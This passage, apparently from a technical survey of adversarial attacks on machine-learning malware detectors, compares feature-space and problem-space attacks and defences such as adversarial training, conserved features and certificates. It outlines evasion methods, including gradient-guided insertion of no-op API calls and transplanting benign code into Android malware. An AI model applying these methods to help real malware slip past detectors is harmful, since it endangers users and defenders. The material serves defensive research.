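Li and colleagues won with 73.60%. Since they did not know what the attacker could change, they trained on small perturbations that ignored both the links between n-grams and the need to keep programs working. They call this adversarial regularisation. After the organisers released the labels, they measured what each part of the defence contributed:

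| Defence | Macro F1, unaltered | Macro F1, altered | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| Counts turned into bits | 88.0% | 35.5% | 50.6% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 88.0% | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| Both | 87.9% | 59.9% | 71.2% |
| Five networks with both | 88.6% | 63.0% | 73.6% |

Turning counts into bits helped very little. Most of the improvement came from training on perturbations, even though many of them could not have come from any program. A defender can therefore benefit from an allowed set that includes impossible perturbations.

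Li and colleagues knew which features the attacker could change in DREBIN, and their defence there correctly classified an average of 98.49% of altered malware when the attacker lacked full knowledge of the detector. It correctly classified 76.02% of the altered AICS examples. They attribute the gap to their lack of knowledge about the AICS attack. But DREBIN has two classes and AICS has five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that knowledge.

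### Learning the rules from data

Writing down every dependency by hand is difficult when the features come from a complicated system. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned the rules from examples and then tested how far these rules limit an attacker. One of their datasets, NSL-KDD, describes harmless network connections and four kinds of attack, and they reduced it to 11 features. The other describes 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and they reduced it to 10 features.

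Their method goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It begins with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each rule that some real example breaks. Suppose the data contain four combinations of network protocol and service: TCP with SSH, TCP with DNS, UDP with DNS, and UDP with NTP. Two rules survive:

- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

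Together they exclude UDP with SSH and TCP with NTP, the two combinations missing from the data. For continuous features such as packet rates, Sheatsley and colleagues first sort the values into ranges.

The form of the rules determines how strict they are. If a rule may list all but one of a feature's values, the surviving rules limit an attacker to the training examples. Sheatsley and colleagues chose the opposite extreme, allowing a rule to name only one value per feature, which gives the attacker as much freedom as the method allows. No rule of that form survives in the protocol example, but the real datasets still produced 5,330 rules for network connections and 1,995 for web pages.

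To make an altered example satisfy the rules, they used a solver for logical formulas. The solver can change up to 20% of the features, starting with those whose values satisfy the fewest rules, and searches for values that satisfy every rule. Like a projection, this aims to move the example into the allowed set, but it does not find the nearest allowed point and it can fail. They also kept each feature within the range observed for the example's original class, as a substitute for checking that a network attack still works.

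Up to 82% of the adversarial examples that projected gradient descent (PGD) produced broke the rules. After more than 10 steps, at least 60% broke them on both datasets. Enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of model accuracy and had the largest effect on phishing pages.

Part of that gain comes from the weakness of the attack. Sheatsley and colleagues count an example as correctly classified if the solver cannot make it comply with the rules, which happened to about 40% of the PGD examples for phishing. PGD breaks many rules because it alters many features at each step, while their own attack alters only the most influential one. After 10 steps, at most 10% of their attack's examples broke the rules, against nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. The rules shrink the allowed set, but they hinder an attacker who takes them into account much less than they hinder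 PGD.

Some learned rules describe the data rather than limit the attacker. Sheatsley and colleagues confirmed that the method had found genuine network rules, for example that a rejected TCP connection transfers no data. But it had also learned that connections with certain errors were spread over many destinations, which was true almost exclusively of attackers probing a network for open services. Nothing in the protocol prevents an attacker from behaving differently. Only 1.7% of held-out real network connections and 0.45% of held-out real web pages broke the learned rules, but each of these is a possible input that the rules exclude.

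The method suits small feature sets best because learning time grows exponentially with the number of features. Learning took three minutes for the network data and seven seconds for the phishing data.

### Attacks that insert calls

Other detectors process the calls in order instead of counting them. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) attacked 14 types of these detectors in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*. Each detector splits a program's calls into windows of 140 and flags the program if it classifies any window as malicious.

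The attacker may insert calls that have no effect, but may not delete, replace or reorder the original ones. An inserted call pushes later calls back, so the last call in the detector's window moves to the start of the next window. The program still makes all its original calls in order, but the first window contains one fewer of them.

The attacker cannot see inside the detector and first trains a substitute on its answers. Rosenberg and colleagues began with 70 programs and generated variations, doubling the set five times to 2,240 examples. For each window that the detector flags, the attack then works as follows:

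1. Choose a position at random.
2. Use the substitute's gradient to find the call whose insertion there comes closest to the most useful change.
3. Insert the call, shifting the later ones.
4. Repeat until the detector classifies the window as benign.

The gradient gives a direction in a continuous space, but no available call changes the input in exactly that direction. Step 2 therefore compares the signs of the change each call would cause with the signs of the gradient. The comparison covers the whole window because inserting a call shifts every later one.

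In a test on 18,000 malware samples, the attack succeeded with 93% to 100% of those detected by the recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. The success rate was 99% for a random forest but only about 70% for a support vector machine and for logistic regression. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the greater difference between these models and the substitute. The reported additions averaged less than 0.005% of a program's calls.

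The attacker does not need to know the window length. When an attacker targeting one recurrent network assumed windows of 100 calls instead of 140, the success rate was almost unchanged at 99.98%, but the reported share of added calls roughly tripled.

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient GAN Based Black-Box Attack Against Sequence Based Machine and Deep Learning Classifiers*, used no substitute model and relied only on the detector's yes-or-no answers. One version inserts calls at random positions. The calls are either chosen at random or copied from artificial sequences that a neural network generates to resemble benign programs. A faster version starts with many insertions and quickly reduces their number while the window still evades detection. They put its success rate at about 90%.

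This attack explicitly limits the number of insertions per window, so the total it allows grows with the number of calls in the program. A limit of ten per window allows 10 insertions in a program with 140 calls and 7,150 in one with 100,000 calls. Robustness at a given limit per window therefore covers very different total changes in programs of different lengths.

### Programs that behave differently on each run

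A newer detector can require many more insertions. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues attacked a 2022 network that describes each call by its category, action and object, such as "registry", "create" and "key". The 2017 method of Rosenberg and colleagues needed an average of 202 added calls (median 110). Their own method, which also uses the gradient to choose where to insert each call, needed an average of 27 (median 12).

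The table gives the share of previously detected malware sequences that evaded the detector when the attacker could lengthen them by a limited percentage:

| Attack | 20% longer | 50% longer | 70% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digregorio and colleagues | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2017 | 64.9% | 85.6% | 92.6% |
| Random insertions | 26.7% | 36.7% | 70.2% |

The newer detector made the older attack more expensive without stopping it, and a better choice of position removed most of the extra cost.

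These figures describe changes to one recorded sequence. A program can produce a different sequence each time it runs, depending on timing, network conditions and other processes. Insertions that work for the recorded run may be in the wrong place in another run, or never occur. The attacker controls a rule such as "before the first call of type A, insert B", but the sequence it applies to depends on the run. An allowed set built around a single vector x does not account for this variation.

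Digregorio and colleagues tried two remedies. One records several runs and designs the insertions for the longest. The other designs them for all recorded runs together, carrying each insertion over to the others until every sequence evades the detector. They then ran the altered programs again and counted the runs that evaded it:

| Maximum added calls | Insertable call types | Based on the longest run | Based on all runs |
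|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2–3% of those recorded | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| 5% | any number | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| 20% | any number | 56.9% | 74.7% |
| 120% | any number | 57.0% | 64.8% |

The 98.6% comes from only 73 runs. Using all the recorded runs generally worked better, but its success rate fell as the limit rose. This is consistent with the rule that a larger allowed set never hurts the best attack, because raising the limit brings in programs that need more insertions, and a plan with many insertions is more likely to fail when the surrounding calls change.

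Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded a second detector that the attacker could not inspect. That detector had missed much of the original malware at its recommended setting, so Digregorio and colleagues lowered its threshold until it wrongly flagged between 10% and 33% of benign programs. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many runs would evade a detector that produces few false alarms.

### Edit distance as the budget

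Comparing two sequences position by position exaggerates the effect of an insertion. Inserting X into A, B, C, D gives A, X, B, C, D, which differs from the original in four of five positions. The edit distance is only 1, because it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.

A computer finds it by comparing ever longer beginnings of the two sequences. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i elements of s and the first j elements of t. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise

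D(i, j) = min{ D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + m }

where m is 0 if sᵢ equals tⱼ and 1 if not. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. For an attacker who only inserts, the edit distance is exactly the number of inserted elements.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, give a certificate for this budget, which is a proof that no change within a certain edit distance can alter the label. They make many copies of a file, delete each byte independently with probability p, and classify what remains of each copy with an ordinary detector. The most common label is the final answer.

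Let q(x) be the probability that the detector calls a randomly shortened copy of malware x malicious. Suppose the attacker substitutes r bytes to produce x′. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r of them, and the original and altered files then leave the same remainder. The two probabilities can therefore differ by at most 1 − pʳ:

q(x′) ≥ q(x) − (1 − pʳ)

The bound also holds for r edits of mixed types. The file stays classified as malicious as long as the right-hand side is above one half. If q(x) = 0.99, this gives:

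| Deletion probability p | Bytes left of 1,000,000, on average | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 0.995 | 5,000 | 134 |

A larger certificate requires deleting more of the file, which makes the detector's task harder. Even if q(x) were 1, the certificate for p = 0.995 would cover at most 138 edits. Huang, Marchant and colleagues report 91% certified accuracy at a distance of 128 bytes with MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes.

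The certificate covers every edit within its distance, including those that would break the program. But 128 bytes is a small part of most programs, and an attacker can get outside the guarantee by appending a few thousand unused bytes. An L2 or L∞ bound on byte values would be even less useful, because it treats byte 100 as closer to 101 than to 200, even though numerical closeness doesn't make two bytes similar in a program.

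### Subtrees in PDF files

The objects in a PDF file form a tree, with branches for the pages, the metadata and other parts. A detector can use one 0/1 feature for each path through the tree. If an attacker copies a branch with 50 paths from a benign document, up to 50 features switch on, so an L0 budget of 20 may rule out this single operation.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, instead count the subtrees directly below the root that differ. Copying the branch then counts as a distance of 1, however many paths it contains. For one inserted subtree, any features in a single branch are allowed to rise from 0 to 1, while all others stay fixed. For one deleted subtree, features in a single branch may fall from 1 to 0. A defender can check each branch in turn by calculating bounds on the detector's score over the corresponding intervals.

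Training with such limits gave an average verified accuracy of 92.27% over three robustness properties. Ordinary accuracy was 99.74%, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.56% of benign files. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who were not restricted to these changes. The strongest attackers needed up to 21 times as many basic modifications to the PDF as against other detectors, which suggests that the robustness extended to changes outside the allowed set.

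### Separate costs for raising and lowering a feature

Lowd and Meek's weighted cost let some features be more expensive to change than others but, like a norm, it charged the same for an increase as for a decrease. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2021), by a group that overlaps with the PDF study's, gives each feature separate limits:

xᵢ − lᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + hᵢ

An attacker can lower feature i by at most lᵢ and raise it by at most hᵢ, and each limit is small if that change is hard to make. Setting every lᵢ to 0 gives the add-only constraint, and setting every lᵢ and hᵢ to ε gives an L∞ bound.

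The method applies to decision trees, which sort inputs by asking whether one feature after another exceeds a threshold. Suppose a tree splits at 10, and the attacker can raise the feature by 5 but cannot lower it:

| Starting value | Reachable under L∞, ε = 3 | Crosses 10? | Reachable with separate limits | Crosses 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 to 15 | yes | 12 to 17 | no |
| 6 | 3 to 9 | no | 6 to 11 | yes |

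The L∞ bound is wrong in both cases, because it makes training guard against a change the attacker cannot make and excludes one that the attacker can make. Cost-aware training finds the examples that the attacker could push across each possible threshold, and chooses splits that still separate the classes when those examples end up on the worse side.

In a case study on Twitter spam, the method raised the cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of the baseline. It was also more accurate than training with an L∞ bound and raised fewer false alarms. The benefit depends on the cost estimates, which come from the defender's knowledge of the field. If an expensive change becomes cheap, for instance because someone starts selling old accounts, the model will have been trained against the wrong changes.

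### Perturbations scaled by correlation

Separate limits still treat each feature on its own. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual bound ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where the matrix Ω sets how much each direction of change uses up the budget. If Ω is the identity matrix, the bound is the ordinary uniform one. A diagonal Ω gives each feature its own weight, for example according to its importance for the classification. To include correlations, they choose Ω so that the squared L2 length becomes δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together in the data. This length is known as the Mahalanobis distance.

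Take two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, such as the number of files a program opens and the number it closes:

| Change | Ordinary L2 length | Mahalanobis length |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both by 1 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| Raise one by 1, lower the other by 1 | 1.41 | 4.47 |

With a budget of 2, the ordinary L2 bound allows both changes, while the correlation-based bound allows only the one that fits the pattern in the data. An exact linear rule, such as shares adding up to 1, is the limiting case. The data never vary in a direction that would break the rule, so the bound allows no change in that direction.

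Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues used these non-uniform bounds for adversarial training on malware, credit risk and spam data. The resulting models resisted realistic attacks better than models trained with uniform bounds. Non-uniform bounds also produced better robustness certificates.

Like other norm bounds, this one is symmetric, so it still needs the add-only constraint if the attacker cannot remove calls. Correlated features also do not have to change together. Most programs close the files they open, but an attacker can write one that does not, and the bound would exclude this change even though it takes almost no effort to make.

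## Whether an allowed feature vector corresponds to a working program

An attacker has to deliver a working file, but the constraints described so far apply to feature vectors, which only describe files. An attack can therefore satisfy all of these constraints and still produce a vector that no working program has.

### From vectors back to objects

A valid vector of raw pixels is already an image, so the attacker only has to save it. The inner layers of an image classifier compute further features, which do not determine the picture. But Pierazzi and colleagues explain that because these layers are differentiable, the attacker can trace the gradient back to the pixels and learn which ones to change.

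For software, the mapping from programs to feature vectors usually can't be inverted or differentiated. A DREBIN vector records which permissions and API calls an app contains, but not how the app uses them. Many different apps share a vector, and some vectors match no app at all. The mapping has no gradient because a program cannot contain a fraction of an API call. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. An attacker with a promising vector has to alter the program, extract its features again and check how close they are to that vector.

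Simple arithmetic can make a feature vector impossible. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues describe a detector for botnet traffic, the messages that hijacked computers exchange with whoever controls them. Its features include the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total number of bytes, which must equal the product of the other two. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) give the example of PDF files, where adding an object and changing nothing else makes the file larger. A vector with one more object and a smaller file size may therefore be impossible to obtain.

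### Four constraints on real alterations

Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define an attack by what happens to the object. The attacker applies a sequence of transformations T to z, and the result T(z) must meet four conditions:

- Available transformations: T uses only changes that the attacker can make, such as adding code but not deleting it.
- Preserved semantics: T(z) still does what z did, as judged by a set of automated tests.
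- Plausibility: T(z) looks like a genuine member of its kind to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: T(z) survives clean-up steps that involve no machine learning, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

The second condition refers to tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. Programs that agree on the tests may still behave differently in cases the tests don't cover. Judging plausibility is even harder to automate, and researchers have often asked experts to do it. The last condition requires A(T(z)) = T(z) for every clean-up step A that the attacker expects, so none of these steps removes anything.

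Pierazzi and colleagues compare attacks from several fields in these terms. Three of their cases show how much the conditions differ:

| | Images | PDF malware | Android malware (their own attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | set any pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255 | add or remove elements of the document tree | add code taken from benign apps |
| Preserved semantics | norm bound | a test run still shows the malicious network activity | the added code never runs |
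| Plausibility | norm bound | the file opens in a reader | the code comes from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | not considered | fails if the defender removes irrelevant font objects | withstands the removal of redundant code |

For images, a single norm bound has to ensure both that the picture keeps its meaning and that nobody notices the change. These are separate requirements for software, and limiting the number of changed features ensures neither.

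### Side-effect features

Suppose an attack on the feature vector x calls for the change δ. When the attacker alters the program to bring this about, other features often change too. An added API call needs valid parameters, and the program may have to import further components before it can make the call. The altered program therefore has the vector

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η contains the side-effect features. They follow from the need to produce a valid program, not from the gradient, so they can raise or lower the malware score. They can also differ from one program to the next, even when the attacker adds the same piece of code.

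In the six-API detector from the account of add-only attacks, malware that uses calls A and B evades detection only by adding exactly D, E and F, which gives a score of −0.4, below the threshold of 0. Suppose that every program must call C before it can call E. Adding D, E and F then also adds C, whose weight of +1 raises the score to 0.6. No working version of this malware therefore evades the detector, even though the attack succeeds in feature space.

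Pierazzi and colleagues compare side effects to projection. The feature-space attack leads to a point outside the set of vectors that programs can have, and producing a valid program moves the vector back into that set. Unlike clipping a pixel, this step has no formula, because nobody can write all the conditions for a valid program as equations. If the feature-space attack found the lowest score in its allowed set, side effects can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. An attack that barely crosses the threshold may end up on either side of it.

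### When a feature-space attack implies a real one

Let R(z) be the set of vectors the attacker can reach by altering z under the four conditions. A real attack exists exactly when R(z) contains a vector the classifier gets wrong. Researchers usually search the allowed set A(x) instead, so their conclusions about real attacks depend on how A(x) relates to R(z).

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if a feature-space attack does. Adding up the feature changes caused by a successful series of alterations gives a perturbation that evades the classifier and satisfies the feature-space constraints, so it is a feature-space attack. The proof depends on the assumption that these constraints permit everything a real alteration can do, i.e. that A(x) contains R(z).

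Their sufficient condition also requires the attacker to know a valid alteration for every allowed perturbation. The two sets are then the same, so any feature-space attack carries over to real inputs. Images meet this condition because the attacker can change each pixel independently. The six-API example fails it because no alteration adds E alone. The condition is stronger than an attacker needs, since one reachable vector that evades the classifier is enough. An attacker can also search only the features that can be changed one at a time, for which the two sets match.

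### An experiment with 170,000 Android apps

To test whether real attacks are practical, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked the original DREBIN classifier, which is a linear SVM, and a hardened version called Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM limits the size of each feature's weight, so an attacker has to change more features. They trained both classifiers on apps from 2017 and 2018, drawn from a collection of 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps. The attacker had complete knowledge of both classifiers.

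The alterations consisted of pieces of code copied from benign apps, each chosen because it contained a feature with a negative weight. Before the attack, the researchers put each piece into a nearly empty app to measure all the features it brought along. They discarded pieces that raised the malware score on balance, which happened even when the intended feature was a benign one. With r as the vector of a piece of code, the attack predicts the altered app's vector as

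x′ = x OR r

and adds pieces in order of how far they lower the score, counting only features that the app lacks. At the end it extracts the features of the altered app to confirm the prediction. The attack also excluded code that would have required a permission Android classes as dangerous, or more than one new permission, because early trials had produced apps with suspiciously many.

In one version of the goal, the score only had to cross the threshold. In the other, it had to fall as low as the scores of typical benign apps.

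| Detector | Goal | Apps altered without a tool error | Evasion among those apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | cross the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| Linear SVM | score like a benign app | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | cross the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | score like a benign app | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% evasion rate excludes apps on which the alteration tool failed. Counting these as failed attacks gives evasion rates of 73.3% to 89.5%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype and see no obstacle in principle. But failures became more common as the attack's goal became more demanding, so an attacker using the same tool would have found Sec-SVM somewhat harder to evade.

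Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, over 50 on average, but this was little extra work for the attacker because one piece of code can add many features at once. The altered apps were similar in size and other statistics for both detectors, and most stayed within the range of benign apps. Adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the protection Sec-SVM provides. The hardened detector was also less accurate before any attack, catching 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for the ordinary SVM.

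The main reason to think the malware still worked is that the added code was designed never to run, so it cannot interfere with the rest of the app. The researchers also installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, which they describe as a basic check because it does not exercise every part of an app.

### Where the add-only rule is too loose

An allowed set is too loose if it contains vectors that no attacker can use. Side effects are one cause, as in the six-API example. Another is that a defender can remove some additions. Pierazzi and colleagues make this criticism of the manifest attack by Grosse and colleagues, because a defender can detect permissions that the app never uses and classes that its code never declares. If the defender removes these before extracting the features, the detector receives the original vector x and the attack fails.

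They raise a similar objection to the calls inserted by Rosenberg and colleagues. A defender who records a program's run can filter out calls that have no effect, such as reading zero bytes from a file. The evasion rates in both studies therefore apply to detectors without such a clean-up step. Adding one makes evasion harder without changing the classifier, though attackers can respond by making their additions look used, as in the Android experiment.

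### Where it is too tight

The same allowed set can be too small for another attacker. Grosse and colleagues allowed at most 20 additions, all in the manifest, while the copied code in the Android experiment changed features outside the manifest and often more than 20 of them. A detector could withstand every attack in the allowed set and still miss the altered apps. Dropping both limits would bring these apps into the set, because the copied code only adds features.

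The add-only rule is too strict if the attacker can remove features. EvadeML, for example, an attack on PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues use as their main test, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious document. A genetic algorithm keeps the most promising variants, and an isolated test system checks whether each one is still malicious.

Attackers can also hide features without removing the behaviour behind them. One way is packing, which stores a program in compressed or encrypted form until it runs. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that detectors based on static features alone recognise packing rather than malicious behaviour. However, Pierazzi and colleagues avoid packing and obfuscation in their own attack because, they note, antivirus companies often flag programs for either one alone.

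### Conserved features in PDF malware

Tong and colleagues propose a rule that lies between forbidding all removals and permitting them all. They call a feature conserved if the attacker cannot change it on its own without destroying the malicious function. Removing the tag that marks a piece of JavaScript, for instance, may disable an attack that depends on the script. With C as the set of conserved features, the allowed set for 0/1 features becomes

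A(x) = { x′ ∈ {0,1}ᵈ : x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in C }

and all other features may change in either direction.

In the six-API example, suppose the malware needs call A but not call B. The add-only rule keeps both calls, which leaves 16 allowed vectors. Treating only A as conserved leaves 32. One of them, with B removed and E added, scores −0.2 and evades detection after two changes instead of three.

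A feature can be common in malware without being necessary to it. Standard statistical methods for selecting features did not find the necessary, or conserved, ones, so Tong and colleagues developed an algorithm to extract them. They then tested four PDF detectors. Two use structural features, 6,087 in one and 961 in the other, that record which paths occur in the document's tree of objects. The other two use 135 features of the content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. One of these represents the features as numbers, and the other as 0/1 values.

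They hardened each detector by iterative retraining:

1. Train the detector on the original files.
2. Run an attack on every malicious training example.
3. Add the altered examples to the training data and train again.
4. Repeat until the attack finds no new examples or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

Step 2 can use either a feature-space attack or EvadeML, so the researchers could compare the two under the same conditions. Ordinary feature-space training protected the content-based detectors against EvadeML but not the structure-based ones. It protected the structure-based detectors too when the attack used in training could not change the conserved features. Whether a feature-space model is good enough therefore depends on the features, even with the same files and attacker.

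Training on EvadeML itself also stopped EvadeML, but detectors trained this way were fragile when Tong and colleagues tried other attacks that alter real files. Detectors trained on the feature-space attack with conserved features withstood those attacks well, including ones that got around the conserved features. A real attack produces only valid files, but it may try only a few kinds of alteration. A feature-space attack can cover more kinds, though some of them are impossible.

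### Training on cheap examples

Feature-space examples are attractive for training because they are quick to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that generating an example against a Windows malware detector took an average of 0.002 seconds with PGD and 45.3 seconds with AIMED, an attack that modifies program files and runs each one to see if it still works. They asked whether training on examples that could not exist would still protect a classifier against realistic ones.

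They tested this in three fields. For text, the unrealistic attack misspells words, while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, PGD changes features freely, while the realistic attack, FENCE, updates related features together so that the vector remains possible and the researchers can convert it back into traffic. For Windows malware, the comparison is between PGD and AIMED. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on examples from the realistic attack:

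| Data | No training on altered examples | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News articles | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet "Neris" | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet "Rbot" | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet "Virut" | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

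Training on unrealistic examples protected botnet detectors completely, text classifiers partly and malware detectors hardly at all. For botnet detection, unrealistic examples from PGD were the better choice, because training on realistic examples from FENCE reduced performance on unaltered traffic more.

Increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not change accuracy against AIMED, and quadrupling the number of misspelled sentences did not help the text classifiers either.

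Making the vectors more realistic was not enough either. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the malware detector on examples from MoEvA2, a feature-space attack that follows explicit constraints, including which features are fixed and how others depend on each other. For example, a program cannot have more recorded imports than its total import count allows. All of MoEvA2's examples satisfied the constraints and none of PGD's did, but the detector trained on MoEvA2's examples scored 75.8% against AIMED, slightly worse than without them.

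The explanation is where the two attacks place their examples in feature space. For each original, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two attacks' changes to the feature vector, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.88 to 0.97 for the botnets and about 0.9 for two of the text collections, but only 0.39 for malware. On the "Neris" data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. For malware, MoEvA2 changed almost nothing except byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed many features that record API imports.

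AIMED also moved malware much farther than PGD or MoEvA2 did, relative to the distance to the nearest benign program. The average ratio was 42.26 for AIMED and about 0.02 for the other two, though a few extreme cases may account for much of the difference. The attacks used in training therefore produced allowed vectors close to the original, while AIMED's changes to real programs produced vectors elsewhere in the feature space.

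The malware test used the same attack for training and evaluation, so the figures for realistic training need some caution. The text experiment included a second realistic attack, PWWS, which substitutes words as TextFooler does. Training on TextFooler raised accuracy against PWWS from 12.2% to 27.5% on film reviews, so in that case the protection extended to a related attack.

### Training on alterations an attacker can make

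Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a malware detector should train on the full range of alterations that an attacker can make, and possibly on nothing else. They reason that adversarial training biases a model towards particular kinds of change and can make it less robust to others. Training on impossible changes might therefore waste effort and make the detector less robust to real attacks.

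They tested the idea on a model that is part of a well-known commercial antivirus product. Its input is a structured text report of a program's test run, which lists details such as the files the program opened and the API calls it made. The reports range from ten words or symbols to hundreds of thousands. A norm bound makes little sense for structured text that varies this much in length.

Their method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Each action is a change to the report that an attacker could cause by modifying the program, and the agent is rewarded for getting the model to classify the report as benign. Every action is possible in practice, so every resulting report is too. The model then trains on the reports it misclassified, and the search starts again. At first nearly every attack succeeded, but after several rounds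 of attack and retraining, the success rate was consistently about 0%.

That figure and the researchers' theoretical guarantees apply only to the set of changes they defined. An attacker who finds a change outside the set is like the other attacks that Tong and colleagues tried on EvadeML-trained detectors, which had not been trained against them. Researchers here list the attacker's options instead of choosing ε, and mistakes in the list have the same effect as an allowed set that is too small.

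### A detector that faces both kinds of attack

Li, Akil and Bertino (April 2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, trained one detector against each kind of attack and tested it against both. The detector, AdvDA, updates itself every month as malware changes, learning from a large set of older labelled programs and a small set of recent ones. It converts each Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network.

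The feature-space attack was PGD with an L∞ bound on the pixels, exactly as for photographs. Nothing in it ensures that a working program has the altered image. The other attack, MalGuise, modifies the program file in ways designed to leave its behaviour unchanged, and learns only the detector's score. The table gives the share of detected malware that evaded after each attack:

| Training | PGD | MalGuise |
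|---|---|---|
| No altered examples | 100% | 13% |
| PGD examples | as low as 3.2% | mostly no better than without them |
| MalGuise examples, recent programs only | 100% | 5% |
| MalGuise examples, old and recent programs | 100% | 3% |

Protecting a detector against one of the two attacks, PGD or MalGuise, did not reliably protect it against the other. Li, Akil and Bertino attribute this to the shape of the changes, since PGD alters every pixel slightly while MalGuise alters a few areas of the image. Protection against PGD also depended on the perturbation budget. Detectors trained with ε = 2/255 failed badly at 8/255, and for one variant the attack always succeeded.

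The 13% rate for the unprotected detector is low because of AdvDA more than MalGuise. In a check on MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time. AdvDA's image network appears to smooth over small local changes, which limits MalGuise's effect. All the rates were measured on malware that every version of the detector had caught before the attack, so they apply to the clearest cases.

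Adding MalGuise versions of the older programs reduced evasion from 5% to 3%, but it also lowered the detection rate for unaltered malware by 32 to 44 percentage points. Generating the examples and training took 18.4 hours a month instead of about 15 minutes. Using only recent programs took 46 minutes and lowered the detection rate by at most 4 points.

This study shows that robustness to PGD is not a general sign that a malware detector is hard to evade. The results may not extend to training on add-only attacks, because the allowed set in the study was an L∞ ball, which suits programs particularly badly.

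### What a feature-space test can establish

Feature-space tests are easier to run than tests on real programs because they need no working malware, isolated machines or tools for rewriting programs. Also, if A(x) contains every vector that a real alteration can produce, a detector that withstands all of A(x) withstands every real alteration. Testing real programs can never show this, because it covers only the alterations somebody has tried.

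| Result of the feature-space test | A(x) covers all real alterations | A(x) leaves some out |
|---|---|---|
| No vector in A(x) evades | no real alteration evades | an alteration outside A(x) may evade |
| Some vector in A(x) evades | a real attack may exist | a real attack may exist |

The guarantee requires that no vector in A(x) evades detection. Showing this takes an exact calculation or a certificate, because a failed search doesn't prove that no evading vector exists. A(x) must also cover every feature vector the attacker can produce. If the attacker can only add code and the features are like DREBIN's, letting every feature rise without limit covers all side effects, since these are also additions. Once the attacker can delete or disguise code, A(x) must also allow features to fall.

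A generous set contains more vectors that no program has, so a detector may fail the test without being vulnerable, as in the six-API example where E requires C. A defender who trains on the whole set may also accept extra false alarms to guard against attacks that cannot happen. Using conserved features removes impossible vectors from the set without excluding possible ones, provided the defender identifies those features correctly.

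A public benchmark now tests malware detectors on both feature vectors and real apps. *DeepTrust* (2025), a paper on a multi-step Android malware detector, describes the competition that the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) held at the SaTML conference in 2025. Its three tracks cover feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks and the gradual change of malware over time. In the problem-space track, detectors are ranked by the share of malware they still catch under attack, and they qualify only if they wrongly flag at most 1% of benign apps. If a detector does better on real apps than on vectors, side effects may have spoiled the attack, or the search for real alterations may have been weaker. If it does worse, the real alterations probably produced vectors that the feature-space attack was not allowed to use or failed to find.

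## Detectors whose score cannot fall when features are added

An attacker who can only add features needs an addition that lowers the detector's score. A defender can rule this out by building a detector whose score never falls when a feature is added.

### Why additions cannot help

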